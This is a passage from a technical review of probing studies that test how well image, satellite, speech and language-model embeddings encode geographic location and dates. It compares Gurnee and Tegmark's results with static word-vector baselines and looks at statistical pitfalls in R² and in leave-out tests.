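For CLIP with the ViT-B/32 encoder, the timeline has a mean error of 8.8 to 9.0 years in 13 dimensions, compared with 9.5 for direct matching. For EVA-CLIP the two methods are about equal, at 7.8 years for the timeline and 7.7 for direct matching. An alternative based on UMAP, a method that flattens curved shapes, did worse with both models. Tekaya and colleagues chose 13 dimensions because the error on the full dataset had levelled off by that point. *TimeLineXR* (Tekaya, Passecker and Zeppelzauer, 2026), a follow-up demonstration that displays the timeline in three dimensions, reports errors of 15.3 years for CLIP and 20.8 for EVA-CLIP, so reducing the timeline to three dimensions loses much of the information about dates.

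The measures of order look better than the errors, but they concern the sentences, not the images. The years on the finished timelines have a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with their true order. This is close to guaranteed for the Bézier version, because its control points are already in order, and Tekaya and colleagues tuned the UMAP version to maximise this correlation. Kernel PCA gives a fairer figure because it reduces the sentence vectors to one dimension without such help. Its correlations are 0.96 for CLIP and 0.92 for EVA-CLIP, though even these could partly reflect spelling, since "1965" and "1966" differ in one digit.

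Tekaya and colleagues describe time in these models as a non-linear structure and contrast it with the linear one that Gurnee and Tegmark, and Heinzerling and Inui, found in language models. The two findings are compatible, because a linear probe can succeed even if the years don't lie on a straight line. If the vectors for successive years were the points $(t, t^2)$, they would lie on a curve, but a linear probe could still read $t$ perfectly from the first coordinate. Kernel PCA with the cosine kernel, which Tekaya and colleagues used, is also the same as ordinary PCA on vectors scaled to length 1. After that scaling, a single direction puts the years nearly in order.

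### Dating the photograph itself

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, test more directly whether image vectors encode when a picture was taken. They used historical colour photographs from five decades, fitted a linear regression to the vectors of 1,060 photographs and used it to rank the other 265 by decade. The table gives the Spearman correlation between this ranking and the true decade.

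| Architecture | Image-only version | CLIP version |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| DINOv2 | 0.57 | – |

The CLIP versions lead by 0.18 or 0.19 with all three architectures, far more than chance would produce with 265 photographs. Text seems to help with dates as it does with places, although here the two versions also learned from different images. On average, the linear probe scored 0.68, a small neural network 0.69, and encoders fine-tuned for the task 0.72. A linear direction therefore captures almost everything about the decade that these methods could extract.

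Some of this requires no knowledge of history. Untrained encoders with random weights still gave an average of 0.32, probably because colour film changed over the decades and even a random encoder passes on overall colour. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, also found that the camera model and image compression affect how similar two images are in these vector spaces. Cameras go in and out of use, so a probe could date a modern photograph by its camera without any clue from clothes or cars. Converting all the photographs to black and white and compressing them identically would remove some of these clues.

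"When" can also mean the season or the time of day. *GT-Loc* (2025) trains a system to predict a photograph's month, hour and location, and compares it with a small neural network applied to frozen CLIP and DINOv2 vectors. Light and foliage directly reveal the time of day and season, so success at this task would be weak evidence that a model can tell which historical period a picture comes from.

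### Satellite images, sound and video

Satellite models summarise a year of images of one spot as a short vector. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings*, tested whether such vectors contain the coordinates of 284 European solar farms. They chose solar farms because the panels look much the same everywhere. When splitting the data, they kept farms within 25 km of each other in the same subset. Ridge regression predicted the coordinates with a mean error of 180 km from AlphaEarth vectors, and 236 and 257 km from those of two versions of Tessera.

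The random guesses in the study missed by 1,350 km, but that baseline is too easy to beat. Four fifths of the farms are in Spain, so always guessing the middle of Spain would do much better. Raw satellite pixel values give a stricter baseline, with an error of about 380 to 390 km. AlphaEarth halves that error, and Tessera reduces it by about a third.

Zhang and colleagues also left out one country at a time. Across three kinds of probe, AlphaEarth's error was 157 to 189 km for farms in the United Kingdom and 232 to 633 km for those in Spain, but at least 884 km for the two in Romania. Transfer to a new country is easier with images than it would be with names, because climate, soil and vegetation change gradually across Europe and are visible in the images, so a probe can extend the trend past a border.

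Speech carries geographic information through accent. In *Do Speech Representations Preserve Regional Accent Across Read and Spontaneous Speech?*, Perez-Toro, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network to predict the home towns of 432 German speakers. With vectors from Whisper, a speech recognition model, the median error was 148 km on speakers reading aloud, compared with 242 km for always guessing the average location. When they trained on one speaking style and tested on the other, the error rose to 363 km, worse than always guessing the average location.

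An error worse than a constant guess suggests that the vectors shift between reading and speaking freely, much as an offset between two languages can ruin an otherwise good probe. Subtracting each style's average vector would test this, but Perez-Toro and colleagues don't report doing so. They found that representations which change less between styles generally transfer better. The error of ECAPA, a model built to recognise speakers, starts higher, at 196 km, but rises only to 208 km. Recognition of nine dialect regions also dropped from 0.36 to 0.27 when the microphone differed between training and testing.

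Other work on sound tests how well systems can locate recordings, not what a probe can read from their activations. *Bioacoustic Geolocation* (2025) trains a system to locate recordings of animals by matching them with vectors for places. In *The Sonar Moment*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 audio-language models to locate 1,444 recordings from around the world. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, was off by 1,548 km on average when the recording contained speech and by 3,727 km when it did not. The spoken language is probably the main clue, so a good answer may depend more on recognising Portuguese, for example, than on recognising how a place sounds.

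Probes for the place or date of a video are hard to find. The nearest result is from *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), which uses linear probes to test whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B encodes whether a clip is running forwards or backwards. The prompt asked only for a description of the video, and the direction became harder to decode as the hidden states passed through the language model. The location of a photograph also becomes harder to decode when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Repeating the video test with a question about direction would show whether direction also remains decodable when the answer depends on it.

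## How much of the result do simple word statistics already give?

Another way to judge a probe's score is to fit the same probe to simple word statistics instead of a language model's activations. Psychologists were measuring what information about places such statistics contain more than a decade before Llama-2.

In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) tested whether newspapers tend to mention neighbouring cities in similar contexts. They used 50 large cities in the United States and samples of three to five million words from each of three newspapers. They counted how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compressed the counts into 300 numbers per word, a technique called latent semantic analysis. They then computed the similarity of every pair of cities and used multidimensional scaling to place similar cities close together on a plane. The table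 gives the correlation between each axis of the plane and the cities' true coordinates.

| Source of the map | Longitude | Latitude |
|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| *New York Times* | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Students in Memphis, average of 28 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

These maps are crude. Even the best correlation, 0.61, corresponds to only 37% of the variance in longitude. But the procedure uses no coordinates, while a probe is trained on thousands of them. The procedure also can't determine which end of a map is north, because flipping the map leaves the distances between cities unchanged.

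Newspaper articles often open with the name of a city and its state, so two cities in Tennessee could look alike just because "Tennessee" follows both. Louwerse and Zwaan also counted how often the city names occur within four or five words of each other in a trillion words of web text. The correlations were 0.36 for longitude and 0.32 for latitude, so the newspaper format can't be the whole explanation.

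The text is the only source of a fictional world's geography. Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, mapped Middle-earth using only *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings*. Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2021), in *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, manipulated which words occur together and found conditions under which standard word-statistics models can no longer reproduce a map.

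### Regression on word vectors

*Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (Gupta, Boleda and colleagues, 2015) used 1,645 cities and 260 countries. It fitted a logistic regression to Word2Vec, a set of static word vectors learned from about 100 billion words of news. The regression predicted latitude, longitude and hundreds of other facts, and was tested on cities and countries left out of the training data. Gurnee and Tegmark cite this literature but say that it covers only a few hundred well-known cities and finds fairly weak correlations, which isn't true of the 2015 study.

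For the test cities, the distances between predicted locations correlated at 0.88 with the true distances. The similarity of the raw vectors had a much weaker correlation with true distance, 0.45 in absolute value. For countries, the correlation between predicted and true distances was only 0.49. One reason may be that most test cities are in the same country as some of the training cities, while a test country is always new to the regression. There were also far fewer countries to learn from, about 156 compared with nearly 1,000 cities.

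Some of the errors reflect what people write about a place. The regression moved Nauru and French Polynesia to the Indian Ocean, where Seychelles and Mauritius are, and pulled Central American countries towards South America. Predictions of when a country was founded were worse than always guessing the average, although the data had founding dates for only about 60 countries. Recovering a map from word vectors was familiar enough by 2017 that *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings* (Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues) proposed using it to test the vectors' quality.

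Liétard and colleagues included Word2Vec in their comparison of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. With a linear probe, Word2Vec cut the average error by 50% relative to shuffled coordinates, less than BERT-Large (56%) but more than the other four models (36% to 47%). With the neural-network probe, Word2Vec did best, at 67% against 59% for BERT-Large. They concluded that the language models do not encode much more geography than Word2Vec. However, Word2Vec was trained on about thirty times as much text as BERT, and its vectors have only 300 dimensions, which makes overfitting less likely with 2,800 training cities. The result is better evidence about those early language models than about what processing a name in context can add.

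### Static word vectors on the released names

Barenholtz ran this comparison on the names that Gurnee and Tegmark had released, using their training and test sets. He tried three sets of static word vectors. One of them, GloVe, looks for vectors $v_i$ and $u_j$ that satisfy

$$v_i \cdot u_j + b_i + c_j \approx \log X_{ij}$$

where $X_{ij}$ counts how often word $j$ occurs near word $i$, and $b_i$ and $c_j$ allow for some words being more common than others. Two words that keep the same company therefore get similar vectors. The vector for "Caspian Sea" is simply the average of those for "caspian" and "sea", whatever their order.

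| Input to the probe | Places, R² | Year of death, R² |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2-7B, as first published | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The static scores cover only names with at least one word in the vocabulary, which is 85% to 92% of the places and nearly all the people. A probe on these averages explains half or more of the variance in location, so roughly that much of the Llama-2 score does not depend on processing the name in context. Barenholtz found about the same at layer 0 of the language models. Word2Vec does worst on year of death despite its large corpus, perhaps because news stories rarely mention people from the Middle Ages.

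To find out what such a probe can pick up, Barenholtz looked for words whose similarity to place names changes with longitude or latitude. Places further east are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and places further west are closer to "ucla" and "purdue". Southern places are closer to "dengue" and "mozambican". Northern places are closer to words including "xerox" and "caterpillar", which he doesn't try to interpret. He also removed the subspace spanned by country names, about 20 of the 300 dimensions. This lowered R² for latitude by 0.095, compared with 0.032 for matched sets of random words. Associations with country names therefore matter more than those with random words, but most of the signal comes from elsewhere in the vocabulary.

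### One vector for each place or person

An average of word vectors poorly represents the specific place or person a name refers to, because "Los" and "Angeles" each carry associations from other uses, and people who share a surname share part of their vector. Barenholtz therefore added static entity vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which learns one vector per article from the words around links to that article and from the articles it is linked with. These vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the historical figures, and the table covers only those places and figures.

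| Input to the probe | Latitude / longitude, R² | Median error (km) | Year of death, R² | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

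The two Wikipedia2Vec rows share a corpus and a training method, so the gain from one to the other comes from identifying the entity. The entity vectors match the R² of Pythia-2.8B on places and of Llama-2-7B on year of death, where the difference is small enough to be chance.

The entity vectors' match with Pythia on places looks much weaker in kilometres, because their median error is twice as large. R² depends on squared errors, so a few huge misses can cancel out many accurate predictions. Suppose one probe misses ten places by 20 degrees each, and another misses nine by 5 degrees and the tenth by 61. The sums of squared errors are almost the same, 4,000 and 3,946, but the median errors are 20 and 5 degrees. Pythia may resemble the second probe because it sometimes confuses a place with one of the same name on another continent. This error can't occur with the entity vectors, because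 Barenholtz matched every name to the right article in advance.

Llama-2-7B therefore outperforms the entity vectors mainly in precision. Its median error on places is less than a third of theirs. Its median error is also about a quarter smaller on year of death, where the R² values are nearly equal.

### How far does the right country get you?

A probe can score well on the world places just by getting the country right. Take towns at latitudes 8, 10 and 12 in one country and 48, 50 and 52 in another. A country-mean predictor is told each town's country and predicts 10 for the first three and 50 for the others. Its errors are 2, 0, 2, 2, 0 and 2 degrees, and their squares sum to 16. The squared distances from the overall mean of 30 sum to 2,416, so

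$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{16}{2416} \approx 0.993$$

The predictor has no idea which town in either country is further north.

On the released places, Barenholtz's country-mean predictor reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama-2-7B's 0.88. A predictor given each person's century of death has an R² that rounds to 1.00. So a model that encodes only which country each place is in could in principle get a high R², as long as the probe supplies each country's coordinates.

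A high R² doesn't show that the model has only country labels, either. A perfect map would also put every place in the right country, and its R² would be just 0.03 or 0.04 higher than that of the labels. One of Barenholtz's tests has the same problem. He removed from the hidden states everything linearly predictable from the country, and R² for coordinates fell to 0.01 or less. But even if the hidden states were exact coordinates, this would leave only the differences within countries, which account for about 4% of the variance, so R² could hardly exceed 0.04.

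### Order within countries and centuries

Barenholtz's correlations within countries are more informative, because the country-mean predictor scores zero on them. Llama-2-7B does better than Pythia-2.8B and GloVe, but its correlation for latitude is only 0.35. Within centuries, no input has a correlation above 0.12 for year of death on the same set of names. Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage lies mostly in coarse sorting into the right country or century.

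To judge these correlations, we need to know what an imprecise but genuine map would score. Suppose a probe's errors are equally large everywhere and take no account of borders. If $w$ is the share of the variance that lies within groups, a least-squares probe should have a within-group correlation of roughly

$$r \approx \sqrt{\frac{wR^2}{wR^2 + 1 - R^2}}$$

With $w$ at 0.04 for latitude, 0.03 for longitude and 0.004 for year of death, the formula gives the expected values below.

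| Input | Latitude, expected / measured | Longitude, expected / measured | Year of death, expected / measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.19 / 0.06 | 0.18 / 0.05 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.34 / 0.20 | 0.32 / 0.12 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.42 / 0.23 | 0.12 / 0.12 |

For dates, ordinary imprecision would produce the measured values. A probe that is typically off by a century can't order people who died in the same century, even if the timeline it reads is perfectly smooth. The low correlation is therefore not evidence that the models sort people into centuries.

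For places, the measured values are clearly below the expected ones, so the errors follow borders to some extent, which supports Barenholtz's description. As a share of the expected value, the shortfall is smallest for Llama-2-7B, which suggests that the better model's results don't come only from identifying countries more accurately.

His own follow-up supports this. After he removed country membership from Llama-2-7B's hidden states and fitted a new probe to what was left, the within-country correlations rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Pythia's rose to 0.47 and 0.49. The ordinary probe presumably does worse because it fits the whole world at once, so large differences between countries dominate its training. The hidden states contain a good deal of information about where places lie within a country that the ordinary probe misses, although extracting it this way requires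 knowing each place's true country.

Barenholtz then removed whatever else the static word vectors could predict linearly. For Llama-2-7B, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 after removing random directions of the same total variance. So simple word averages account for some of the finer ordering but leave most of it unexplained. He did not run this step with the entity vectors, which would be a stronger baseline.

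### Leaving out whole countries and centuries

Gurnee and Tegmark had anticipated the problem of country labels. They pointed out that a model might hold a separate yes-or-no feature for each country, and that the probe could multiply each feature by that country's latitude and add up the results. The geographic information would then come only from the probe. To test this, they left one block at a time out of the probe's training data and measured the proximity error on that block. The table gives the averages for Llama-2-70B.

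| Block left out | Error with the block in training | Error with the block left out |
|---|---|---|
| country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| century of death | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| decade of artwork | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| year of headline | 0.182 | 0.200 |

If the hidden states held only unrelated country labels, a probe trained without France would have no weight for the French label and would put every French town near the average of its training data. Guessing the average still gives a lower proximity error than the 0.5 expected from random predictions. For example, if eleven towns lie along a road at 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 km, and each is left out of training in turn, the probe might put the missing town at 50 km and place the other ten correctly. The average error for the missing towns would then be about 0.25. Gurnee and Tegmark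 note that the errors for unseen blocks are clearly better than 0.5, but this comparison makes the error of 0.164 for unseen countries look more impressive than it is.

The maps of their probe's predictions are better evidence. The probe usually places a country left out of its training data in the right direction from the average of that data, but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has learned its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. They accept that a hierarchy of labels could produce the same pattern. For example, if Portugal were left out, a label for southern Europe would still move its predicted location in the right direction.

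Leaving a century out of the probe's training data is an easier test than leaving out a country. Without the 17th century, the data still includes people from the 16th and 18th, and the gap is about as long as the probe's usual error. Countries have neighbours too, but language and institutions can change abruptly at a border.

### Leaving out whole continents

Barenholtz left out much larger blocks, one continent at a time, and predictions from every input were then worse than predicting the mean. The table gives median errors in degrees for latitude and longitude, with R² calculated over all five continents together.

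| Continent left out | GloVe | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 24.7 / 32.9 | 19.5 / 16.9 |
| Americas | 19.1 / 141.9 | 26.6 / 152.5 |
| Asia | 12.0 / 76.9 | 6.5 / 70.3 |
| Europe | 37.8 / 38.7 | 34.4 / 23.6 |
| Oceania | 61.2 / 168.2 | 54.4 / 147.8 |
| R², all five | −0.52 / −0.89 | −0.22 / −0.64 |

A longitude error of about 150 degrees for Oceania would put much of Australia near the longitude of Britain. We would expect this kind of mistake from a probe that relies on language and culture, since Australian places share many associations with British ones. The entity vectors fail too, with an R² of −0.03 for latitude and −0.68 for longitude.

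These results are compatible with the original ones. A probe trained without France can still learn from Belgium and Spain, but one trained without the Americas loses almost a third of the places and has no training examples near them. The measures also differ. A prediction that is off by thousands of kilometres can still have a low proximity error if few other predictions land closer to the target, whereas R² depends on the squared error in degrees.

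The negative values also look worse than they are, because the "mean" in R² includes the missing continent, which no probe could learn from the other continents. With the six towns from before, a guesser who sees only one country would predict 50 for the towns around 10, and 10 for the towns around 50, for an R² of about −3. The same calculation with approximate centres of the real continents gives a baseline of about −0.7 for longitude and −0.4 for latitude. Llama-2-7B is hardly better than this baseline on longitude and somewhat better on latitude. Such poor transfer gives little support to the idea of a single global coordinate system, but a linear probe might also fail if the model's map were curved like a globe instead of flat.

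For historical figures, Barenholtz used five periods with roughly equal numbers of people. The table gives median errors in years.

| Period of death left out | GloVe | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 935 BC to 1150 | 644 | 538 | 509 |
| 1151 to 1385 | 174 | 191 | 133 |
| 1386 to 1599 | 156 | 137 | 108 |
| 1600 to 1814 | 183 | 133 | 97 |
| 1815 to 2021 | 398 | 328 | 337 |
| R², all five | −0.11 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

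With random splits, the median errors are 174, 139 and 101 years, so the probes do about as well as usual in the three middle periods. That agrees with Gurnee and Tegmark's result for centuries, even though these gaps are twice as long. The large errors are in the first and last periods, where a probe has to predict dates earlier or later than any in its training data.

GloVe also works on the middle periods, so filling a gap in the timeline does not require a language model. But overall R² is positive for both language models and negative for all the static vectors. The entity vectors score lowest, at −0.27, even though they match Llama-2-7B on a random split, so knowing the right entity does not explain the language models' advantage here.

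### What can decoding settle?

Gurnee and Tegmark also offer evidence other than R². Besides the direction of unseen countries, they point to single neurons that track place or time, though these neurons received no coordinates or dates in training. One time neuron's activation correlates at 0.77 with the release dates of artworks, and fixing its value changed the decade that Llama-2-7B predicted. A static vector has no output to change, so comparisons with static vectors can't explain such results, as Barenholtz also says.

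The neuron evidence doesn't show which format the model uses, though. When Gurnee and Tegmark set one space neuron to zero, five of the ten predictions that worsened most were of the word "Europe", for example in a sentence about Mount Etna. Zeroing a neuron that encodes either continent or map position would have that effect. They guess that the model uses a mesh, representing each place as a mixture of nearby reference points at scales from continents down to neighbourhoods. This mesh would be a kind of map, but it is also close to the coarse sorting that Barenholtz describes.

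Barenholtz argues that decoding accuracy can't distinguish a representation of the world from word associations, because fixed associations also support accurate decoding. Places in one country share a currency, institutions and neighbours, and people from one century share events and vocabulary. He does not claim that language models lack world models. The entity vectors show only that associations can account for most of the score once someone supplies the right entity.

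This is a convincing objection to inferring a world model from R². But word associations and a map may not be alternatives. Louwerse and Zwaan turned word associations into a map with a standard scaling method, and *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) argues that a geographical map does not strictly require any spatial computation. If so, a model could learn a usable map from the same associations, and the important question is whether it can do things with the map that a list of associations would not allow.

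Barenholtz acknowledges limits to his comparison. The entity vectors are given the identity of each place or person, whereas a language model has to work it out from the name. They also come from Wikipedia, which is the source of the place data. Names with entity vectors are easier for every input, and on places without one, Llama-2-7B's R² is only about 0.70. But averaging static word vectors ignores word order, so their scores probably understate what word statistics can give.

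He also tested only two of the six datasets and two models, the larger with 7 billion parameters. Static vectors might do quite differently on the other four datasets. A headline has many informative words to average, while the names of schools in New York may give little information about which street they are on. Larger models might also order places better within countries or transfer better to unseen continents.

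He proposes reporting every probe result next to the result from static vectors for the same items, and adding items whose names suggest the wrong answer, such as Moscow, Idaho. A probe that only averages word associations should place the town too close to Russia, whereas a language model could use the full name to override those associations.
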